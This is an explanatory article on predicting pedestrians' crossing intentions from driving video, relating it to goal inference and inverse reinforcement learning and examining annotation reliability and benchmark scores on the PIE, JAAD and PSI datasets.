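# What predicting the intentions of pedestrians and cyclists shows about inferring goals from behavior

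## Actions, intentions, goals and rewards

Researchers in driver assistance and automated driving try to predict what pedestrians and cyclists will do from a few seconds of video or other sensor data, so that a vehicle can brake or steer before one of them enters its path. Engineers often call this predicting intentions. A similar inference, from what people do to what they want, underlies value learning, the project of having an AI system learn what people value from their behavior or other evidence and act on it. Traffic is a convenient place to study this inference because recordings are plentiful and the next few seconds usually show whether a prediction of movement was right.

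A person is standing at the kerb beside a bus stop as a car approaches. The driver can see where the person stands, which way they face and perhaps a glance up the road. The person then puts a foot on the road. They may be starting to cross or leaning out to see whether the bus is coming. *PIE* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a widely used set of dashboard-camera recordings, gives this as a case that a system using only past positions might interpret as a crossing.

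### Four things to infer

An action is what a person observably does, such as stepping off the kerb. An intention is a present commitment to do something, such as cross the road. Nobody can observe it directly, and the person may never act on it. A goal is the outcome or place the person is trying to reach by forming intentions, such as the shop opposite or an office at the end of the bus route. A reward function assigns numbers to situations or actions according to how much the person values them. It can specify what a goal leaves open, such as how much danger or delay the person would accept on the way.

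A driver who is right about a pedestrian's action can still be wrong about the intention behind it, and the same is true of the goal behind the intention and the rewards behind the goal. Suppose the driver expects a pedestrian to put a foot on the road, and they do. If the driver concludes that they mean to cross, when they only want to look for the bus, the driver got the action right and the intention wrong. On another day the same person does mean to cross, and the driver recognizes this but assumes they are heading for the shop, when they want to catch a bus from the stop on the far side. The mistake makes no difference until that bus pulls out and the person stays put because they no longer have a reason to cross. Even a driver who knew about the bus would not know whether this person would run through a gap in the traffic to catch it or wait ten minutes for the next one, because that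 depends not just on their goal but on how they weigh ten minutes against the danger.

A model can predict a pedestrian's intention correctly and still get the action wrong. *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024) treats intention as a precursor that leads to action only if circumstances permit, so a person may want to cross and never get the chance. Rasouli and Kotseruba trained one model to estimate both intention and action from the same clips. It got both right in 63% of samples, only the intention in 10.9%, only the action in 22.6% and neither in 3.5%, so it got exactly one right in about a third of the samples. Being right about intention is a weak standard here, because it means only that the model agreed with the averaged opinions of people who watched the clips.

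Researchers do not use these words consistently. In *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction*, Yao, Atkins and colleagues (2021) note that many earlier studies used "intention" for the goal of a pedestrian's path, but reserve the word for the inner will to act. A review, *Pedestrian Simulation* (2021), distinguishes desire (the future a person hopes for), belief (what they think is the best way to get it) and intention (how they want to go about it), and adds that some traffic researchers use "intention" for the type of action a pedestrian wants to perform next. People with the same goal may act differently because their beliefs differ. For example, someone who wrongly thinks the last bus has gone may cross the road, while someone else with the same goal waits at the stop.

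### Crossing prediction and trajectory forecasting

Most of the engineering work takes one of two forms. One is crossing prediction, which means predicting whether a pedestrian will cross in front of the car carrying the camera. *TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) describes a current system. It takes about half a second of input: the rectangle around the pedestrian in each video frame, the car's speed, and images of the scene. It then gives a yes or no prediction of whether the pedestrian will start crossing between one and two seconds later. To make this prediction, the system forecasts the pedestrian's rectangle and the car's speed for the next two seconds. It also builds a small graph of distances and angles from the pedestrian to the road, the sidewalk, two other pedestrians and two vehicles. The graph does not include bus stops, although the images may show them. Yao and colleagues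 gave their model the positions of bus and train stops as a separate input.

Landry and Akhloufi call the output "crossing intention", though it is a forecast of an action. Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, distinguished a pedestrian's internal decision to cross from their future presence on the road. Most papers do not make this distinction. Rasouli and Kotseruba found the phrases "intention prediction" and "action prediction" about equally common in the literature, and with few exceptions both meant predicting actions. At the bus stop, a system that predicts "will not cross" is correct if the person stays on the kerb, whether they never meant to cross or meant to and gave up, and the loose wording obscures this difference.

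Trajectory forecasting asks for future positions instead of a yes or no. In the formulation of a survey, *Trajectory Prediction Meets Large Language Models* (2025), the system learns a conditional distribution

P(future positions | past positions, context)

where the context may include maps, images, the people nearby or guesses about where the person is heading. In the standard protocol for two common pedestrian datasets, which *Intention Enhanced Diffusion Model for Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) follows, the system receives 3.2 seconds of positions and predicts the next 4.8 seconds. The usual scores, as a review titled *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) defines them, are the average distance between predicted and actual positions over the whole path and the distance at its last point. When a system offers several forecasts, researchers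 often count only the closest. A forecast could trace the step off the kerb to the centimetre and contain nothing about the reason for it.

### Bayes' rule for goals

Reasoning from behavior back to goals has a standard form in probability theory:

P(goal | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". One computes the product on the right for every candidate goal, then scales the results to add up to 1. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses this rule as the basis for a theory of how people understand one another. In this theory, an observer infers a person's goal by reversing the planning that leads from a goal to actions.

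The likelihood, P(behavior | goal), requires a model of how a person with that goal would act on this street, including which moves are open to them, the drawbacks of each, and how reliably they pick the good ones. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) explains that an observer can estimate the likelihood by imagining the other person's planning. The better an action serves the goal, the more likely it should be. The prior, P(goal), requires a list of the goals people might have at this spot and how common each one is before anyone moves. A goal missing from the list has probability zero, and no observed behavior can change that.

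Some invented numbers show how much each factor affects the answer. Suppose 80% of the people at this kerb are waiting for a bus and 20% want to cross the road. In any few seconds, 10% of those waiting step onto the road to look for the bus, while 60% of those who want to cross step out. For a person who has just stepped out, the products are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for waiting and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for crossing, so the probability that they want to cross is 60%. If the bus stop were further down the street and only 10% of the people here were waiting for a bus, the same step would make that probability 98%. If the stop stayed where it is but the observer wrongly believed that only 1% of those waiting step out, the observer would get 94% from the same footage instead of 60%.

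### Rewards, policies and identifiability

A goal is a single target, whereas a reward function, r(s, a), assigns a number to taking action *a* in situation *s*, for example one number for each minute of waiting and another for stepping in front of a car. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as a 30% chance of stepping out when the bus is late and the road is clear. Researchers can estimate people's policy from enough video of their behavior, but the video doesn't record their rewards.

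To get from one to the other, researchers assume that people seek a large total of reward over time. Let Q(s, a) stand for the total a person can expect from taking action *a* now and acting sensibly afterwards. The softmax choice model, also called Boltzmann rationality, then supposes that people choose better actions more often, though not always:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

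with the sum running over all the available actions a′. The number β measures how consistent the person is. If stepping out is worth one unit more than waiting, someone with β = 1 steps out 73% of the time and someone with β = 3 does so 95% of the time. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss.

The formula can be interpreted in two ways. Baker and colleagues use it for an agent whose choices are somewhat noisy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists reach the same formula by assuming that people always take the best action, but for reasons the researcher only partly sees. A person who steps out at an odd moment may have made a mistake, or may have just read on their phone that the bus will stop across the road. Both interpretations give the same predictions of how often people step out, but they differ in what they imply about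 what people value, because only the unseen reason is part of a person's preferences.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the estimation of a reward function from observed behavior, given an assumption of this kind about how rewards produce behavior. If *f* stands for the assumption, the task is to find a reward function *r* for which

f(r) = π

where π is the policy that people were observed to follow. The equation may have many solutions. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely, and a reward function fails the test whenever a different one leads to the same policy; *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the condition in formal terms. The softmax formula supplies an easy example. It contains β and Q only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving β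 changes no probability at all. Strong preferences with erratic choices look exactly like weak preferences with steady ones.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out mathematically which reward functions cannot be told apart with each of several kinds of data. This ambiguity is often harmless because, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasizes, all the reward functions that fit the data may lead to the same outcome in a given application.

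### Why an inference can fail

An answer about the person at the kerb can be wrong or missing for four reasons. The quantity being inferred may not be identifiable from any amount of this kind of data, the relevant information may not have appeared yet, the model may be misspecified, or the label used to score the answer may be invalid. The distinction matters because fixing one of these problems does not fix the others.

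Suppose the bus is the only way to reach the office. One commuter wants to get to work and is indifferent to buses, while another enjoys the ride and would be just as happy to take the bus anywhere else. Nobody could distinguish the two from ten years of footage of the stop. Their goals are not identifiable from this behavior, and only another kind of evidence would help, such as asking them or watching what they do once a tram line opens. The difference matters in practice because, as Rawat and Rust show, an estimated reward function can reproduce every observed choice perfectly and still predict the wrong behavior once the environment changes.

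Sometimes an observer only has to wait for the evidence that distinguishes two goals. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues, 16 participants watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals and rated, at various pauses, which goal it was heading for. As long as the path was close to the shortest route to two of the goals, A and B, participants rated them about equally likely. One step past the wall in the maze, towards A or B, resolved the doubt. Participants also drew conclusions from actions the dot didn't take. When the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B and the dot went around the wall anyway, they thought B less likely. Similarly, someone waiting for a gap in traffic and someone waiting for a bus can stand at the kerb in the same way for a while, and an observer who can't yet tell which is which has made no error. A driver can gain time to find out by slowing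 down.

A misspecified model is one whose assumptions exclude the process that produced the data. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs back the other way. Their simplest model gives each agent one fixed goal, so it can explain her path only by treating her as a very noisy walker with a low β. Versions that allow a change of mind, or an errand on the way such as posting a letter, can explain her path better, and the change-of-mind version came closest to the participants' judgments in the maze experiment. According to *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which uses the softmax model, that model can account for unsystematic departures from the best action but leaves out other forms of approximate rationality. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*,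 instead modeled agents who plan as they go and replan. Their method outperformed Bayesian versions of IRL at inferring goals, including from behavior that failed or doubled back. More footage does not correct a misspecified model, and can increase the probability it assigns to the wrong goal. In the numerical example, the observer who thinks that people waiting for buses stay on the kerb will grow surer that the person intends to cross each time the person leans out to look.

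The last kind of failure is in the scoring. JAAD, another widely used set of dashboard-camera recordings, includes labels for crossing intention. Rasouli and Kotseruba report that its annotators assigned "no intention to cross" to bystanders, meaning people who did not interact with the camera car or whom the annotators deemed irrelevant, and "intention to cross" to everyone else. Under that rule, a person who steps out to look for the bus and makes the driver brake would count as intending to cross, and a system that correctly recognized a waiting passenger would be marked wrong. Rasouli and Kotseruba left these labels out of their experiments. Rasouli and colleagues considered it infeasible to record true intentions, since somebody would have to interview people on the street and watch what they did after the car had passed, so the PIE labels rest on viewers' judgment. Labels for actions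 avoid this problem because the video normally shows whether the person crossed.

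## What observers thought 1,842 pedestrians wanted

To collect the viewers' judgments used for the PIE labels, Rasouli and colleagues filmed a little over six hours of daytime driving in downtown Toronto and picked out 1,842 pedestrians close enough to the road to interact with the driver. They left some pedestrians unlabeled. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, includes a frame in which two people who are plainly crossing have no label, while everyone with a label is marked as not crossing.

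For each pedestrian, the researchers cut a clip of about three seconds. It usually ended 1.5 to 3 seconds before the person began to cross in front of the car or, if they didn't cross, before they left the picture. The first and last frames stayed on the screen for four seconds each, with a red arrow above the pedestrian. Participants watched the clip once, then answered the question "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" on a five-point scale from a definite no to a definite yes, with three degrees of uncertainty in between.

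Five people watched all 1,842 clips in a laboratory. Rasouli and colleagues then bought ten more answers per clip on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. These answers came from residents of Canada and the United States, who would know the local rules of the road. In total, more than 700 people gave 27,630 answers.

Nobody asked the pedestrians themselves, since Rasouli and colleagues considered interviews infeasible. The car met a new labeled pedestrian every twelve seconds on average.

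To train their own model, they averaged the answers for each clip and rounded the average to yes or no. This rounding hides a lot of doubt. When Rasouli and Kotseruba later divided the same averages into three equal bands, 1,285 pedestrians fell in the band for wanting to cross, 329 in the band for not wanting to, and 220 (12%) in the unsure band between them.

### Wanting to cross and being seen to cross

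Rasouli and colleagues compared the rounded answers with what the camera recorded next:

| | Seen crossing in front of the car | Not seen crossing in front of it |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers thought they wanted to cross | 512 | 898 |
| Viewers thought they did not | 2 | 430 |

Viewers judged that 1,410 of the pedestrians wanted to cross, but 898 of those (64%) did not cross while on camera. York University's download page, *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset*, lists slightly different counts, which give 63%.

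Viewers were asked whether each pedestrian wanted to cross the street at all, but the annotators recorded a crossing only if the person crossed in front of the camera car while it was filming. The 898 may therefore include people who waited for the light and crossed behind the car, crossed the side street instead, gave up and went home, or were waiting for a friend and never wanted to cross. Only those who gave up failed to carry out an intention, and the viewers were wrong about those waiting for a friend. So the figures don't show that pedestrians give up on nearly two crossings in three.

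Traffic lights probably explain many of these cases. In Rasouli and Kotseruba's test set, 54% of the half-second samples labelled for crossing intention come from moments when the camera car had a green or yellow light. People who want to cross the car's path then have to wait, while those who want to cross the side street can often go at once. Neither counts as a crossing in the data. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2021), who introduced another set of dashboard-camera recordings in *PSI*, point out that people do not or cannot always do what they intend, which psychologists call the intention-behavior gap. PIE cannot be used to measure the size of that gap at the kerb.

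The two people who crossed after viewers said they did not want to are better evidence. If the viewers' answers had been unrelated to what pedestrians did next, there would have been about 120 such people among the 514 who crossed. Rasouli and colleagues found the low number reassuring because failing to foresee a crossing is the dangerous mistake. But viewers avoided that mistake partly by answering yes for 77% of all pedestrians, and PIE does not include a count of how many of those answers were wrong.

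### How closely the viewers agreed

Rasouli and colleagues had no true answers to compare the ratings with, so they measured how much the viewers agreed with one another. They used the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from consistent differences between clips rather than from differences between viewers or chance. They reported 0.97 for the laboratory group and 0.93 for the online group, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

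This statistic has one version for a single person's ratings and another for the average of a group's ratings. *Personality in the chimpanzees of Gombe National Park*, a study in which people rated the temperaments of apes, gives both formulas. The PIE figures are for group averages, with five people in the laboratory group and ten in the online group.

Averaging raises the result a great deal. Let *S* be the variance between clips and *N* the variance of individual ratings of the same clip. The reliability of a single viewer is then *r* = *S* / (*S* + *N*). An average over *k* viewers leaves *S* as it is and divides *N* by *k*, so its reliability is

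R = S / (S + N/k) = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. Solving it for *r* gives the reliability of one viewer in each group:

online: r = 0.93 / (10 − 9 × 0.93) ≈ 0.57

laboratory: r = 0.97 / (5 − 4 × 0.97) ≈ 0.87

So a little over half of the variation in individual online answers came from the clips, and the rest came from the viewers, their screens or chance. *Better Together*, a study of how consistently people grade intelligence reports, directly shows the same effect of averaging. With the same reports and grading scheme, the correlation was 0.50 for the average of two graders and 0.90 for the average of fifteen.

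Rasouli and colleagues describe agreement as slightly lower online than in the laboratory, and suggest this is because the online group was more varied and watched in uncontrolled conditions. For single viewers, the difference is more than slight. Part of it comes from using different versions of the statistic. The laboratory version excludes constant differences between viewers, such as one person rating every clip a point higher than another, while the online version includes them.

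Exact agreement was less common than the correlations might suggest. In nearly 17% of clips, 14 of the 15 viewers chose the same point on the scale. Many of the remaining differences may be between a definite yes and a probable one, which matter little. The two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.90, so a new group of viewers would probably produce similar averages. The figure of 0.93 would not apply to a dataset with one annotator per clip, or to how well a single driver reads pedestrians.

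### Whether agreement is evidence of accuracy

One can reasonably argue that viewers who agree this much are mostly right. They answered separately, and the researchers recruited them in two different ways. All of them presumably had long experience of crossing streets. If each person misread the clips in their own way, the mistakes would largely cancel in the average, leaving what the clips showed about the pedestrians.

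Schmidt and Färber (2009), in *Pedestrians at the kerb*, showed observers films of natural traffic, masked different kinds of information, and asked whether a pedestrian would cross in the next moment. Observers made more errors only when they could see nothing but the pedestrian's trajectory. They must have been getting useful information from something else in the films, presumably the pedestrian's posture or surroundings.

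Averaging viewers' answers does not remove a mistake that they all make. If all fifteen viewers assume that a person standing at a corner wants to cross, they will agree perfectly about someone who is waiting there for a friend, and they will all be wrong. In the Spearman-Brown formula, a shared mistake about a clip is part of *S*, the consistent difference between clips, so it can increase the reported agreement.

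Elahi, Li and Tian (2024), in *Exploring Collective Theory of Mind on Pedestrian Behavioral Intentions*, found a mistake of this kind. They made 70 clips from 24 driving videos, ending each clip one, three or five seconds before a chosen moment. For 34 clips, the pedestrian started or stopped walking at that moment, and for the other 36, the pedestrian kept walking or standing. The researchers collected ten answers per clip for each of three wordings of the question, from 120 people.

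In one wording of the question, observers had to say what the pedestrian would be doing after the stated number of seconds. The group's answer was "the same as now" for 61 of the 70 clips. The group was correct for 53% of all the clips and predicted only 5 of the 34 changes. In another wording, observers had to say whether the pedestrian would start walking, or start standing, after that time. The group was then correct for 67% of clips, including 79% of those that ended one second before the moment in question, and predicted 27 of the 34 changes.

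The scoring rule makes the improvement look larger than it was. Elahi and colleagues counted a clip as correct if at least five of its ten answers were correct, so ties counted as successes. Ten people tossing coins would score 62% under that rule. Individual answers were right 51% of the time with the neutral wording and 52% with the wording about change. The new question clearly removed the group's lean towards "no change", but it hardly made individual predictions more accurate. The scoring rule did not create that lean, since the group missed 29 of the 34 changes even though ties counted in its favor.

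Two features of this experiment limit what it implies for PIE. Nearly half of the clips contained a change, whereas on a real street someone who is walking will usually still be walking a second later. The participants may have been applying a habit that is sensible in ordinary traffic. Elahi and colleagues also scored predictions of future actions, not of intentions, so a person who wants to cross but is still standing after five seconds counts as "continued standing".

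Even so, the experiment shows that the wording of a question can make a group lean heavily one way. Rasouli and colleagues used one wording, which mentioned only crossing as a purpose, so their data cannot show how many of the 1,410 people would have kept their label if the question had been "What is this pedestrian waiting for?" *Can Reasons Help Improve Pedestrian Intent Estimation?* (2024) extended the dataset by having annotators choose from a list of reasons for each pedestrian's intention, such as giving the car right of way. But the annotators could see the existing intention label, so their reasons explain the label without testing it.

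The viewers' agreement shows that they were responding to something in the clips, and the small number of unexpected crossings shows that a "no" from them helped predict what the pedestrian did in the next few seconds. But neither shows whether the 898 people who did not cross in front of the car, almost half of the dataset, had wanted to cross. For those people, the numbers would be the same whether the viewers read their intentions correctly or only shared an assumption.

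### Bus stops, phones and changes of mind

In ten clips the average answer was exactly 3, or "not sure". These clips showed people who were close to the kerb or had already stepped onto the road, but were occupied with a phone or another person. Viewers also could not tell people waiting for a bus from people waiting to cross when a bus stop was near a crossing. Rasouli and colleagues put such borderline cases at about 3% of the dataset. Standing still seems to be the common element, since the pedestrian was mainly standing in 78% of the unsure samples in Rasouli and Kotseruba's test set.

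A longer clip of someone at a bus stop would often show what they are waiting for. But someone absorbed in a phone with one foot on the road may not have decided anything. More footage would not reveal a decision they haven't made, so "not sure" could be the right label in that case. The average alone does not show whether observers were unsure or disagreed with each other. Fifteen answers of "not sure" average 3, and so do seven of "definitely", seven of "definitely not" and one of "not sure".

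Jing and colleagues designed the annotation of their PSI dataset partly to deal with these difficulties. They drew 196 encounters at random from more than 3,000 in which a car and a pedestrian were at some moment on a collision course. Between 9 and 24 licensed US drivers, from a pool of 74, annotated each 15-second clip. The drivers marked every frame, rather than the clip as a whole, as "Cross", "Not Cross" or "Not Sure" and gave a reason whenever their estimate changed.

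PSI's annotators also answered a narrower question. They estimated whether the pedestrian intended to cross in front of this car before it arrived. Jing and colleagues argue that earlier datasets mix two kinds of intention that philosophers distinguish. A future-directed intention is a general plan, such as a plan to cross the road, while a present-directed intention leads straight to action. A pedestrian waiting at a red light plans to cross but does not intend to step in front of the car now. The right answer for this person is "yes" to PIE's question and "Not Cross" to PSI's, so pooling the two sets of labels would combine answers to different questions.

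Jing and colleagues measured disagreement as the share of annotators who did not give the most common answer at a given moment. Averaged over the whole clip, this share was below 20% in more than 58% of scenes. But in more than 30% of scenes it rose above 50% at some point, meaning that fewer than half the annotators agreed on any one answer. Annotators also chose different frames as the point at which a pedestrian's intention changed. A single label per clip hides these disagreements, and Jing and colleagues criticize the common practice of applying an intention label from one critical frame to all the others.

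Researchers then have to decide what to do with disputed clips. The supplement to the dataset paper, *PSI* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025), describes training a model with the loss

L = (1/n) Σ (1 − dᵢ) × BCE(cᵢ, ĉᵢ)

where *n* is the number of pedestrians, cᵢ is the majority's answer about pedestrian *i*, ĉᵢ is the model's prediction, and dᵢ is the share of annotators who disagreed with the majority. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the answer. If 23 of 24 annotators agree, the clip has a weight of 0.96, and if they split 13 to 11 its weight is 0.54. The stated purpose is to keep the model from being distracted by situations that even human drivers find difficult. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point, though accuracy here means agreement with the majority.

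Weighting clips by annotator agreement changes how strongly each clip influences the model, but not the label the model learns from it. A clip that annotators split 13 to 11 on is still labeled "crossing", with about half the usual weight. A model trained only on such clips would learn to predict "crossing" with near certainty, although almost half of the annotators disagreed. Training it to predict the split itself would preserve that disagreement, and PSI includes the individual answers needed to do this. The weighting also doesn't protect against shared mistakes, since a clip that all 24 annotators misread receives full weight.

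### Asking the pedestrians

Interviews could show which of the 898 had wanted to cross. People who crossed behind the car and people who gave up would both say they had, and an observer on the pavement could tell these two groups apart. Counting those who had been waiting for a bus or a friend would show how often viewers see an intention that isn't there. The answers would also test whether viewers who agree are right more often than viewers who don't, which is an assumption behind any method that discounts disputed clips.

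No published study appears to have asked pedestrians what they intended and had observers rate film of the same people, but some have done part of this. In *Why People Cross* (2004), respondents stood at the kerb in real traffic and said how they would choose to cross, without crossing. In work published by the National Academies, surveyors asked people who had just crossed questions such as whether they had gone out of their way to cross there, then added details from video, such as whether anyone had pressed the button. Interviews and video can evidently be combined, but a survey of people who have crossed misses everyone who wanted to cross but did not.

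Pedestrians also declare an intention when they push the button at a traffic light. *New traffic light system automatically recognizes pedestrians' intent to cross the road* (2019) describes a camera system that detects that a person wants to cross three to four seconds before they push the button. Researchers could use button presses to check such guesses without interviewing anyone. But Wyman, Breuer and Hurwitz (2022) report that engineers in Washington County, Oregon, often saw pedestrians push both buttons on a pole that served two crossings, whichever crossing they meant to use. Other people never press a button, and most kerbs don't have one.

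A useful check would need fewer than 1,842 interviews. Interviewers at a few corners and bus stops could ask people who had stood at the kerb while a camera car passed whether they had wanted to cross, and viewers could rate the film later. Suppose viewers thought that 100 of the people who did not cross in front of the car had wanted to, and 90 of those 100 said they had. The true share among similar pedestrians would then probably be between about 83% and 94%. The interviewers would have to wait until the car had passed, because asking someone at the kerb might change what they did next. Even then, someone who had been undecided might settle on an intention only to answer the question.

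## What crossing-prediction benchmarks measure

Because intentions are unknown, most researchers test their systems on predicting crossings, which the camera records. *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2021) proposed the test that most later work follows. The test requires a system, such as TrajFusionNet+, to predict from 16 video frames, or about half a second, whether a pedestrian will start crossing one to two seconds later.

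The clips come from PIE and JAAD. *Are They Going to Cross?* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017) introduced JAAD, a set of 346 short videos from North America and Europe in varied weather. PIE has nearly ten times as many frames, but all of them show Toronto in clear weather. Researchers use JAAD in two versions. The smaller, the behavior subset, concentrates on people who are crossing or about to cross. The full version adds the other visible pedestrians, most of whom are away from the road and never cross.

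Researchers usually report five scores. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Precision is the share of "will cross" answers that are right, and recall is the share of actual crossings that the system predicted. The F1 score combines these two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The last score, AUC, is the probability that the system rates a randomly chosen person who crosses as more likely to cross than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

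### Scores for giving the same answer every time

Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, counted how many pedestrians cross in each dataset. Their counts can be used to calculate what a system would score if it ignored the video and always gave the same answer. The table compares that score with the scores of two recent models by Landry and Akhloufi. It uses TrajFusionNet+ (2026) for PIE and the full JAAD, and its predecessor, TrajFusionNet (2025), for the behavior subset.

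| | PIE | JAAD, full | JAAD, behavior subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians who cross | 28% | 19% | 62% |
| Accuracy of always giving the more common answer | 72% | 81% | 62% |
| Accuracy of the model | 93% | 89% | 74% |
| F1 of always answering "will cross" | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| F1 of the model | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| AUC of the model | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.68 |

On PIE, the model makes about a quarter as many errors as the constant answer. On the full JAAD it makes a little over half as many, and on the behavior subset about two thirds. The behavior subset is probably the hardest because it leaves out distant bystanders, who are easy to identify as not crossing. F1 is also misleading on this subset. Landry and Akhloufi list an F1 of 0.73 for PCPA, a 2020 model, but answering "will cross" every time would give 0.77. PCPA's AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

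In Landry and Akhloufi's comparison, accuracy on PIE rose from 82% for a 2020 model to 93% for PedFormer in 2023. TrajFusionNet+ equalled that figure in September 2026. Rahman, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MTF-Net*, also report 93% on PIE, with a higher AUC of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.90. Their JAAD scores, 93% accuracy and an F1 of 0.89, exceed earlier results by more, but they divided JAAD into training and test data in their own way. Their precision, recall and accuracy together imply that about a third of their test samples were crossings, which matches neither standard version of JAAD.

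Published score tables contain other mismatched rows. Landry and Akhloufi's table lists PedFormer with 93% accuracy, 0.65 precision and 0.46 recall on the full JAAD. If about a fifth of the samples were crossings, that precision and recall would give about 85% accuracy, so the test data must have had a different share of crossings. Rahman and colleagues list the original PIE model as a baseline with 79% accuracy and an F1 of 0.87. Those figures are possible only if the correct answer was "yes" for about 80% of the samples. That is close to the share of pedestrians who viewers thought wanted to cross, but only 28% did cross. The row seems to come from a test of intention, while the table compares it with tests of action.

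### Testing intention and action separately

Rasouli and Kotseruba trained four existing models on both tasks, using half-second samples from PIE. For the action task, the models had to predict whether the person would cross in front of the car one to three seconds later. For the intention task, they had to classify the person as wanting to cross, not wanting to cross, or falling in the unsure band between. The labels for this task came from the averaged answers of people who had watched the clips.

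All four models receive the pedestrian's position in the picture and the car's motion. SFGRU and PCPA also use images of the pedestrian and their immediate surroundings, along with estimates of body pose. BiPed and PedFormer rely mainly on movement, plus a simplified map of the scene.

Rasouli and Kotseruba also reported balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over the classes. This measure is less sensitive to how common each answer is. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.50 with two classes and 0.33 with three, however uneven the class sizes are.

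| | Action: accuracy | Action: balanced | Intention: accuracy | Intention: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFGRU | 83% | 0.75 | 76% | 0.41 |
| PCPA | 86% | 0.81 | 75% | 0.42 |
| BiPed | 89% | 0.84 | 73% | 0.41 |
| PedFormer | 89% | 0.85 | 70% | 0.45 |
| Always the more common answer | 72% | 0.50 | 75% | 0.33 |

The models did well at predicting actions and badly at estimating intentions. Only SFGRU estimated intention more accurately than a system that always answers "wants to cross", and only by about a point. The balanced scores are above 0.33, so the models learned a little about the viewers' judgments.

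It's hard to tell how much of this is due to the models. The viewers had watched about three seconds of video and the models had only half a second, so the models lacked some of the information. The labels are also doubtful near the edges of the bands, where one viewer's answer can move a pedestrian from "unsure" to "wants to cross". Rasouli and Kotseruba also used models that other researchers had designed to predict actions, changing what they were trained to output but keeping the default settings, so a model designed to predict intention might do better.

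Each pedestrian supplies several overlapping samples, about 6.5 on average in the action data. A stricter scoring rule tests whether a model is consistent about the same person. It gives the model credit for a pedestrian only if the model is right on every one of that person's samples. Under this rule, balanced accuracy on action fell to between 0.61 and 0.76, with PedFormer the best. On intention it fell to between 0.27 and 0.31, below the 0.33 that a model would still get by always giving the same answer.

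The models' answers fluctuated even though each pedestrian had a single intention label. Some changes might otherwise be reasonable, because a person can change their mind in two seconds. A car that acted on the fluctuating answers might brake, release the brake and brake again for someone who was standing still.

### Which inputs help with which task

Rasouli and Kotseruba conclude that images and pose matter more for predicting intention, while movement matters more for predicting action. The evidence for action is fairly clear. BiPed and PedFormer had the best scores on PIE, and all four models did worse on JAAD, which has no precise measurements of the car's motion. On a third task, predicting which part of the picture the pedestrian would be in three seconds later, PedFormer had a balanced accuracy of 0.42 on PIE, while the others scored between 0.18 and 0.23.

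The evidence is weaker for intention. SFGRU, which uses images, was the most consistent over a pedestrian's whole track and had the highest precision. But PedFormer, which mostly uses movement, had the highest balanced accuracy. The four models also differ in architecture, so differences in their scores may not come from their inputs. A better experiment would test one model with and without images.

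PedFormer did better on both tasks when pedestrians were walking than when they were standing. Its average precision, a summary of precision at different levels of recall, was 0.93 for the actions of people who were walking and 0.82 for people who were standing. For intention, the figures were 0.54 and 0.42. This is probably because someone walking towards the road reveals more in half a second than someone standing beside it. Rasouli and Kotseruba suggest that models of intention need to consider subtler clues, such as which way a person faces and whether there is a bus stop nearby.

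### The camera car's speed

A system can predict crossings from the camera car's speed without learning much about pedestrians. Rasouli and Kotseruba sorted their test samples by the car's speed during each half-second video. The pedestrian went on to cross in 792 of the 1,002 samples where the car was standing still, and in 25 of the 692 where it was going faster than 30 km/h.

From these counts, a rule that predicts a crossing whenever the car is standing still, and never otherwise, would have an accuracy of 85% and a balanced accuracy of 0.78. Both figures are better than SFGRU's, and the accuracy is only a percentage point below PCPA's, although the rule uses no information about the pedestrian's behavior. It would miss all 463 crossings in front of a moving car, which are the ones a driver most needs to know about.

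Traffic lights probably explain much of the pattern. In the same test set, people crossed in 68% of the samples in which the camera car faced a red light and in 15% of those with a green or yellow one. Drivers' reactions may explain some of the rest. If a driver sees someone about to step out and brakes, the system can infer from the falling speed what the driver has already noticed. The samples end between one and three seconds before the crossing, which leaves time for the driver to react, but we can't tell from the counts how often this happened.

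Landry and Akhloufi tested how much their system depends on speed by training it without that input. On PIE, accuracy fell from 93% to 90%, and recall fell from 0.88 to 0.76, meaning the system missed about 24% of crossings instead of 12%. On the full JAAD, which records speed only in categories such as "decelerating" and "moving fast", accuracy fell by one point. The earlier TrajFusionNet lost more accuracy on PIE, dropping from 92% to 88%.

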